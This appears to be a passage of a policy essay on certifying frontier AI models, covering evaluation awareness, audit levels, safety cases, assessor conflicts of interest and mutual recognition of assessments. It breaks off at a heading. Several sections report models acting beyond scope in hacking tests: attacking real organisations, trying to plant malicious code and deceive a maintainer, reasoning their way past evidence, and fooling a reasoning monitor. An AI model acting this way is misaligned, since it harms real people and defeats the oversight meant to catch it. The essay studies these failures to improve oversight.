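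The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Sending 300 rewordings of one request provides much less evidence than sending 300 different requests. Attackers are another problem, because they don't behave like average users. If a safeguard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each attempt, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

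### When a model recognises the test

Even a large and varied set of tests can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises them. Car regulators have had this problem. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

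Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. UK AISI uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model recognising an evaluation and changing its behaviour as a result. To make its tests more realistic, the institute built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report results from this kind of test in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They gave four frontier models safety research to do in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for sabotage. They confirmed no instances, though two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do the research. The Opus preview raised the possibility of a test unprompted less often than Sonnet did, but both could distinguish tests from real use when the researchers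 asked. A model may therefore be able to recognise a test without mentioning it, so an assessor can't treat the lack of a mention as proof that the test was realistic.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview considered whether it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts. A test's starting point can also affect the results. The model did not turn to sabotage when AISI gave it an ordinary task, but the results differed significantly when AISI started it partway along a path towards sabotage.

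### What Anthropic's own tests missed

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own accounts.

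Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments on the transcript of Claude Mythos 5, a model it supplies only to selected organisations. Researchers restarted the model partway through the run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real when they hadn't seen the rest of the run. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task.

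Anthropic admits that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us" of a problem this serious. It had never given its models a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain. It calls building tests that give a representative picture of real behaviour an open research problem.

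The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth incident, from January. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no more cases as serious. The four incidents took place in seven runs. An outside auditor who picked a million of the 481 million transcripts at random would have had less than a 2% chance of finding any of the seven. An auditor would have to search for warning signs, such as connections to real web addresses, as Anthropic eventually did.

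Reading a model's written reasoning would not have been enough either. Anthropic tested a new automated monitor that checks this reasoning for sabotage and reckless behaviour, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The company's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour.

### Two analyses of one incident

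UK AISI had an incident of its own in July. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately leaving internet access on, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer. The attempt failed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on its generally released models, and took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. That is about 21%, but with so few runs, the true rate on this one challenge could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

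On 23 October the institute and the company each published an analysis. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments in simulated copies of the original challenge. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. The attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that this matters beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

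Anthropic restarted several models from a particular point in the incident transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) gives the results, which appear below next to those of a separate exercise that Anthropic reported in September.

| Anthropic's comparison | What the models faced | Mythos 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | A simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope | Harmful action in about 80% of runs | About 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 |
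| October | A restart from one point in the AISI transcript | Attack in 83% of runs | 0–13% for three other models |

The 83% comes from runs restarted at a point where the model had already come some way towards the attack, which is one reason it is so much higher than the original nine in 43. It does not mean that Mythos 5 would attack in five out of six fresh runs. The method is still useful for comparing models, because each one starts from the same situation.

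Newer models did much better in both comparisons, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Brinsa reports that Anthropic doubts the models did better because they recognised the test. AISI says it is unclear whether they did, because newer Anthropic models mention being evaluated far more often in AISI's own tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the same disagreement over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

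AISI's caution seems better supported. A model that recognises a simulation might behave well because it suspects that someone is checking, so its real failure rate would be higher than the measured one. But it might also attack more freely because it believes that nobody can get hurt, so the real rate would be lower. In September's exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic itself warned against drawing strong conclusions from the result. An assessor cannot correct the measured rate without knowing which effect is larger.

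Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. They found similar problems in other companies' models, though less prominently than in Mythos 5. A certifier could adopt this recommendation and also give less credit for good behaviour when the model recognised the test. This would sometimes be unfair to a model that was right that nobody was at risk, but Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real.

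A certifier would also have trouble choosing a pass mark. If it refused to certify models that misbehaved in more than 20% of runs, the newer models would have passed October's test, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would have failed September's.

### How deep an audit goes

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell a light audit from a deep one. At higher levels, auditors assume less and depend less on what the company gives them. For example, an auditor checking a company's claim that its monitoring software stops AI agents from escaping their test environments would rely less on the company's own information at AAL-4 than at AAL-1.

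- At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on the company's information and can mainly describe a particular system. They might stage 500 escapes and report how many the software stopped.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. They could read incident records, interview engineers, and report whether the software also covers models that only employees use.
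- At AAL-3, auditors would accept still fewer of the company's assumptions. They might use records of computing power to check that no agent had run without the software.
- At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception on any important point, such as a hidden group of computers where agents run unmonitored.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible and would need research and trials. The strongest statement a certifier could make today would therefore depend partly on trusting the company, and usually on its consent to be examined.

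Higher levels would help against a dishonest developer, but less with a problem that the developer has not noticed. Auditors with complete access to Anthropic in June might have confirmed that it was hiding nothing and still missed the biased reasoning, as Anthropic had. To find it, they would have needed to invent a test that the company had not thought of. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, and to check that tests measure what they are supposed to and resemble real conditions, which may matter as much for safety as access to secrets.

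### Arguments instead of checklists

An auditor with a checklist asks whether the developer tested its model, trained its staff and wrote an incident plan. A developer can meet every requirement on the list and still have a dangerous model, as is also possible under ISO/IEC 42001. Some industries, including nuclear power, railways and offshore oil, use safety cases instead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The company has to explain why its tests and precautions are sufficient, and the assessor looks for the weakest step in the argument.

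Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk come close to this. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 sets out its argument as numbered claims. It argues that dangerous goals are unlikely, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and that the company's alignment tests found none. It also claims that the model could not have undermined those tests, and addresses evaluation awareness under that claim. An assessor who doubts that the tests were realistic can see which claim would be undermined.

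METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in February 2026. It read the unredacted report, judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for withholding the redacted parts from the public, and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). This review is much closer to what a certifier would do than a completeness check by the OECD.

But in January an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so neither the company nor METR could have considered it in February. The incident might not have changed the conclusion, since it involved an unfinished version and Anthropic's preliminary view is that it was no worse than the other three. Still, even a reviewer with full access to a safety case can only weigh evidence that somebody has found.

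Companies also write the safety cases for their own products and want those cases to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case assumed from the start that the plane was safe and missed the dangers that destroyed it. A certifier could guard against this by paying a separate team to write the best case against release.

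A safety case is at least easy to revise. In August 2026, after the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but that it had raised the estimate because of uncertainty. Anthropic's report also included a review by Mythos 5, the model whose reasoning the company criticised in September. A certifier should not count that review as an independent opinion.

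### What voids a certificate

A certificate can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. An assistant that only drafts emails for a person to check can do limited damage. Tests of it in that role reveal little about the risks if the customer later lets it send emails, open attachments and follow the instructions inside them. Brinsa therefore wants approval to cover a specific combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. He cites an Anthropic model that sent the police a false tip about a killing while carrying out sample tasks on web pages. Its instructions ruled out several kinds of action, but nobody had thought to forbid submitting forms.

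Brundage and colleagues suggest that each audit finding should list the conditions under which it holds, and should lapse automatically when an important one fails. For example, a finding might hold only while an AI agent has no internet access. It would then lapse as soon as an engineer connected the agent to the internet, even if the certificate had ten months left.

A certificate with only an expiry date would have stayed in force for those ten months. Shorter terms would help, but assessors would spend much of their time re-examining things that had not changed.

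Reassessment after a change uses assessors' time better, but it works only if somebody notices the change. When a misconfiguration left Anthropic's test environments open to the internet, the company believed they were closed, so it would not have reported the new access even if a rule had required it to. A developer could also split a large change into small ones that each fall below the threshold for reassessment. Dangers can increase even when the product stays the same, for instance when someone publishes a new way around its safeguards.

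A certificate therefore needs an expiry date as well as triggers. Brundage and colleagues would use both, with periodic checks for governance and other things that change slowly, and would add automatic monitoring for software that changes constantly. The Institute for Security and Technology also favours repeated authorisation and live monitoring over a single test before release. Automatic monitoring matters most for AI agents, because customers can change an agent's permissions in a minute without telling the developer or the certifier.

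### Results that would settle the disagreement

Assessors could start by predicting, before a release, how often the model will take certain harmful actions in real use, then comparing their predictions with the developer's logs six months later. If they had predicted fewer than one failure in 100,000 tasks and the logs showed one in 2,000, their tests would not be good enough to support a certificate. Accurate predictions for several releases by different developers would be strong evidence for supporters of certification, at least for the kinds of failure that logs record. Predictions about very rare catastrophes would be almost impossible to check this way.

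Blind trials would show whether auditors can find problems that somebody has hidden. In 2025 Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams identified the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its training data, failed. This supports giving auditors deeper access, but the trial involved only one model, and the organisers knew it had a flaw. Certifiers would need many such trials, including some with harmless models to learn how often auditors raise false alarms.

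To settle the dispute between Anthropic and AISI, researchers would need tests that models can't distinguish from real work, perhaps using sealed copies of real companies' systems with records of genuine tasks. If newer models still attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in these tests, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger. If the difference mostly disappeared, certifiers could not rely on the improvement measured in ordinary tests. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents and may find causes that the company missed. It will have access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

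The critics would have the stronger case if predictions kept failing and auditors kept missing planted flaws. Certifiers could still attest to a company's security and whether it had kept its promises, but they would have to leave the model's future behaviour off the certificate.

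## Who pays and controls the assessors

An assessor that can find a dangerous flaw may still have reasons not to report it. Suppose a testing company has four clients, all AI developers, and each pays it $5 million a year. If it fails one of them, it may lose a quarter of its income, and the other three may look for a more lenient assessor. Even without a bribe, the company can call a borderline result a pass or leave an awkward test out of its plan. A lax certifier does this deliberately to win business, but an honest one can drift into it.

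A government assessor does not need developers' fees, but it answers to politicians, who may want a national champion to pass or a troublesome company to fail. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models, two months after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report that the administration also chooses which organisations may use the most advanced models, although the White House calls the arrangement voluntary. Even if such a government's testers were honest, a developer that got a bad result could easily claim they were biased.

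### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on paying assessors comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit. For many of them, a private auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the results of an experiment that changed how this audit market worked.

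The old system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. But plants chose and paid their own auditors. Plants that reported a price paid an average of 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

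Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
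- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules. Only 56% of their readings met the legal limits, 29 percentage points below the share the auditors had reported. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied.

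About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) This moderate drop shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the few most extreme readings are capped. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserves its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

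Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but that comparison was not randomised. They also warn that, given more time, the engineers might have colluded with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. Safeguards much like those in current AI proposals, such as removing bad auditors from a register, had not been enough. Honest reports reduced pollution only where severe penalties were likely, so an honest report on an AI developer may achieve little if the developer faces no consequences.

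Random assignment would work less well for frontier AI than it did in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year, all doing similar work. With about a dozen frontier developers and a handful of specialised assessors, a developer could guess which assessor it would get and stay on good terms with all of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an assessor would at a frontier developer. They add that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, but that recent American experience suggests this is not enough without regulatory oversight.

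The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy, because two competent teams can test the same AI model and reach different conclusions, whereas a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and get close to the truth. A possible substitute is for an organiser to hide a known fault in a model, as Anthropic's researchers did in blind trials, and pay assessors partly according to whether they find it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper that proposes much the same contract, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it.

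### Breast implants and the 737 MAX

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was its notified body. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, when about 300,000 women had PIP implants.

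PIP paid TÜV, but there is no good evidence that TÜV ignored the fraud to keep a client. The rules also required too little of TÜV. The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though it had to act on signs that a device might not comply. A French appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021, 11 years after the discovery of the fraud. EU law now requires surprise audits of medical device makers.

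Boeing had a closer relationship with its assessors because it employed some of them. American law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the regulator while the manufacturer pays them. By November 2016, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight control software much more power to push the aircraft's nose down, and key FAA engineers later said they had not known about the change. The software contributed to both 737 MAX crashes. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a congressional committee later published, 39% of respondents who did delegated certification work said they had perceived undue pressure.

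A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each of these employees and forbids managers from interfering with them. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, because the people who understand a new model best usually work for its developer.

### Who can assess a frontier developer

In March 2024, TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described METR, which then had 20 employees, as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. This autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI have between them named six outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Faculty. The British and American government institutes bring the total to eight. Others can do parts of the work, but a regulator would have very few candidates to examine a whole company.

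The assessors get their money from different sources. METR relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing power. Faculty belongs to Accenture, a consultancy that also helps clients use Anthropic's models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. UK AISI is publicly funded, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

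Careers can also create conflicts of interest. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked how the British government had assessed the conflict when Matt Clifford stayed on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. ARIA does not assess models, but in such a small field an assessor may well hope to work for the developer they are examining.

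Nearly all these organisations need the developer's permission to test a model. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that American government testing depends on agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested over 30, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

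### AISI and Mythos 5.1

In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, and the Financial Times reported that AISI had not been able to test it beforehand.

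The report appears to be correct. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. It also quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. This last claim is harder to confirm. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the government declined in January to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute tests.

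It is less clear who made the decision. Politico reported later in September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Kelly reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, Anthropic may have been following the government's wishes with Mythos 5.1 as well.

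The request was for a delay, not a permanent ban, and AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. The EU has had similar trouble. Its cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks and still lacked Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A foreign assessor may therefore need the consent of both the developer and the developer's government.

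### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to put outside evaluators inside Anthropic with the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

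Other evaluators have more limited arrangements than METR. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Faculty's work is at an early stage. Anthropic also plans a level between METR's and SecureBio's, at which evaluators could publish without approval but would see less than METR does.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. But regulators choose those inspectors, while Anthropic chose METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security consultant objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and that keeping up with the documents will take most of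 their time. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people who are free to choose what they investigate could still find a good deal.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; it can use what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or it can establish the point independently |
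| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

One good feature of Apollo's terms is that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Even so, thezvi argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors are there for a short time, cannot read the company's internal chat, and can talk only to certain people. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed agree, and although they may have a grievance, the published terms support them. None of the four projects checks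 whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, a check that an auditor in Illinois will have to make from 2028.

### Remedies

| Remedy | What it would change | Main difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a regulator | Developers could not shop for a lenient assessor | There are few assessors, and politicians may influence the choice |
| Pooled fees | No assessor would depend on pleasing one client | Whoever runs the pool gains power over the assessors |
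| Rotation | Assessors would have less time to grow close to a client | Each new team needs months to learn the company |
| Assessor liability | Negligence would cost the assessor money | A small non-profit could not pay for a catastrophe |
| Publication rights | Developers could not bury a bad finding | Redactions may remove the evidence |
| Statutory access | Developers could not shut assessors out | A law may not cover a model the developer keeps abroad |

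Publication rights are the easiest to introduce, since Anthropic has already granted them to METR. They also protect against political pressure, because a minister would find it harder to suppress or rewrite findings that the assessor can publish itself. But a developer that grants these rights voluntarily can choose not to renew the contract.

Pooling fees should be combined with assigning assessors to developers, because an assessor with a guaranteed fee would still want to please a developer that could replace it. A manageable fee of $10 million a year from each of a dozen developers would raise $120 million, 12 times the annual budget of the US government's own testing centre. A board whose members serve fixed terms could choose the assessors and publish its reasons, making it harder for companies or a minister to control them. Because there are so few assessors, the board would have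 to match their skills to developers instead of drawing lots, and spend some of the money on training new teams.

Rotation looks less promising on its own, because Gujarat's auditors cheated despite the three-year limit. Rotating individual assessors would suit AI better than replacing whole organisations. American accounting firms must already change the partner in charge of a public company's audit every five years, though the firm can stay.

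Liability should depend on what the assessor did. If assessors had to pay for every disaster at a company they had examined, none would take the work. A narrower rule could make them liable for ignoring warning signs or reporting tests they had not run, and require them to carry insurance. Lawsuits would be slow, as TÜV's case was, but the rule would at least discourage invented results like the readings Gujarat's auditors used to submit.

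A legal right of access would deal with refusals. Narayan has defended Britain's voluntary system but has not ruled out a law on testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Such a law could require tests before a company offers a model in Britain. It would probably not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to organisations in the United States.

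## How mutual recognition has worked in other industries

If a country's own assessors cannot get access to a model, the country would have to rely on an assessment made elsewhere. Governments already do this for medicines, aircraft and computer security. Some have accepted one another's inspections for decades, but others signed agreements they never managed to use.

### Three degrees of recognition

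Suppose an Australian company wants to export an electric heater. The importing country might accept an Australian laboratory's measurement of how hot the casing gets, but have its own certifier decide whether the heater passes. It might go further and accept an Australian certificate that the heater meets the importing country's rules. Or it might accept Australia's rules as equivalent, so that any heater that can legally be sold in Australia can also be sold there.

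A country that accepts foreign test results saves the cost of repeating the tests. If it also accepts foreign certificates, it has to trust a foreign certifier's judgement about whether a product meets the importing country's rules. Accepting the foreign rules themselves means letting another country decide how safe some of the goods in its shops must be, which few governments will do.

*The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) found only two examples of countries accepting each other's rules for goods: the EU's internal market and an arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. The EU supports its version with common legislation and a court that can overrule governments. Australia and New Zealand have similar laws and incomes, but they still exempt some goods, including gaming machines, veterinary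 chemicals and certain risky foods. The more than 130 other agreements the paper counts leave each country's rules unchanged and cover only the assessment of whether products meet them.

A country can recognize foreign assessors without getting recognition in return. Japan, for example, has designated a few foreign bodies to assess electrical appliances for its market without signing an agreement with their governments. This approach could suit a country that has no assessors of its own for others to recognize.

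### Accreditors who check one another

ILAC's arrangement, which let the laboratory in Taiwan test helmets for the American market, covered laboratories and inspection bodies. The IAF ran a similar one for bodies that certify management systems, products and people. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced ILAC and the IAF on 1 January 2026 and now runs a single arrangement with the same coverage. Existing accreditations remain valid. ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, reports that 156 accreditation bodies were among the first members.

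An accreditor applies to join a mutual recognition arrangement for a particular scope, such as testing or the certification of management systems. Experts from other accreditors read its files, interview its staff and watch it assess a laboratory to see whether the accreditor notices the faults it should. They judge it against ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies. If they approve, the accreditor becomes a signatory for that scope, and its peers normally re-evaluate it at least every four years. An accreditor that has signed only for testing gets no recognition for the certifiers it accredits.

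UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". This promise was made by accreditors, not governments. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) chooses to rely on it, while the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, itself assesses the laboratories that certify electrical equipment.

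A regulator can have good reasons to refuse recognition. A competent laboratory may still run a test that does not address the danger the regulator is worried about. Accreditors may also go easy on colleagues who will evaluate them in a few years. If a product that the regulator let in kills someone, the public will blame the regulator, not an accreditor in another country.

Governments can make recognition under this private network a legal obligation. In their trade agreement, Canada and the EU committed to accepting assessments from each other's accredited bodies in many sectors. Correia de Brito and colleagues describe this as a lighter model, because the two governments do not have to designate every assessor themselves.

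### Six sectors across the Atlantic

In 1998, after four years of negotiations, the EU and the United States signed the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition*, agreeing to accept each other's assessments in six sectors while keeping their own rules. Its preamble required any recognition to give as much assurance as the importing side's own procedures. Each sector had its own annex with a trial period, during which regulators were supposed to learn to trust each other.

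| Annex | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Began operating in December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility, or whether devices disturb one another | Began operating in December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | Operated from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | Never operated |
| Medical devices | Never operated; defunct by 2003 |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Never fully implemented; a new annex took effect in 2017 |

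Correia de Brito and colleagues estimate that the three annexes that worked at first covered only about a fifth of the trade negotiators had hoped to include. Even those three had less effect than it seems. The EU began to let makers of telecommunications equipment declare their own conformity, so American exporters had less need for a recognised certifier. American boatbuilders already had long relationships with European certifiers and mostly kept using them. The boat annex covered only safety and stopped working after the EU added requirements on noise and emissions.

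The electrical annex failed because the United States and the European Union disagreed about who should check the laboratories. European manufacturers could declare most household appliances safe themselves, while OSHA required certification by laboratories it had approved. Under the annex, OSHA would rely on European authorities to visit laboratories in Europe, but it demanded to make its own visits and rejected some applications because they were incomplete or not in English. The European Commission thought this broke the agreement. American exporters could already sell in Europe fairly easily without the annex, so the United States had little reason to compromise.

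For medical devices, the two sides differed over how to classify risks and how much control regulators should have. They extended the trial period by two years but never finished the trust-building exercises. They continued to cooperate in other ways, and the FDA could still accept foreign laboratories on its own terms.

### Twenty-one years to recognise a factory inspection

Medicine factories must follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on matters such as cleanliness, record-keeping and ingredient testing. Under the 1998 annex, the FDA had three years to decide whether European inspectors were as good as its own. It thought this meant examining the law and practice of every EU member state, and it wanted European officials to take part in joint training and inspections, but it never completed the work.

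The two sides kept running pilot projects. A 2012 law gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections, and from 2014 its staff observed European inspectorates auditing one another. The revised annex took effect on 1 November 2017. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) gives the dates on which the FDA recognised each country. France, Italy and Spain were in the first group, Germany followed in June 2019, and Slovakia was last, on 11 July 2019. Recognition for human medicines therefore took 21 years from the original agreement. The FDA did not finish assessing veterinary medicine inspectors until 29 May 2026.

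This recognition has limits. According to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the agency does not recognize Malta's inspections of sterile medicines, and it recognizes Slovakia's only for one narrow class of ingredients. The agreement still excludes human vaccines. Each side can also inspect factories in the other's territory at any time, but expects to do so only in exceptional cases.

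The FDA was unusually slow to recognise European inspections. European agreements on the same kind of inspection began operating with Australia and New Zealand in 1999 and with Canada in 2003, according to EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*. Canada had to assess much the same European authorities as the FDA did, so the number of countries cannot fully explain the delay. The FDA was larger and more used to working alone, and Correia de Brito and colleagues argue that an independent agency may see recognition as a loss of control.

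Mutual recognition of drug factory inspections between the EU and the US has nevertheless been useful. Inspectors who don't have to repeat a visit to a well-run factory in Ireland have more time to visit one with a poor record elsewhere. Importers no longer have to retest each batch of medicine if the manufacturer has already carried out the required tests. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to use FDA inspections of factories in other parts of the world, case by case.

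### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

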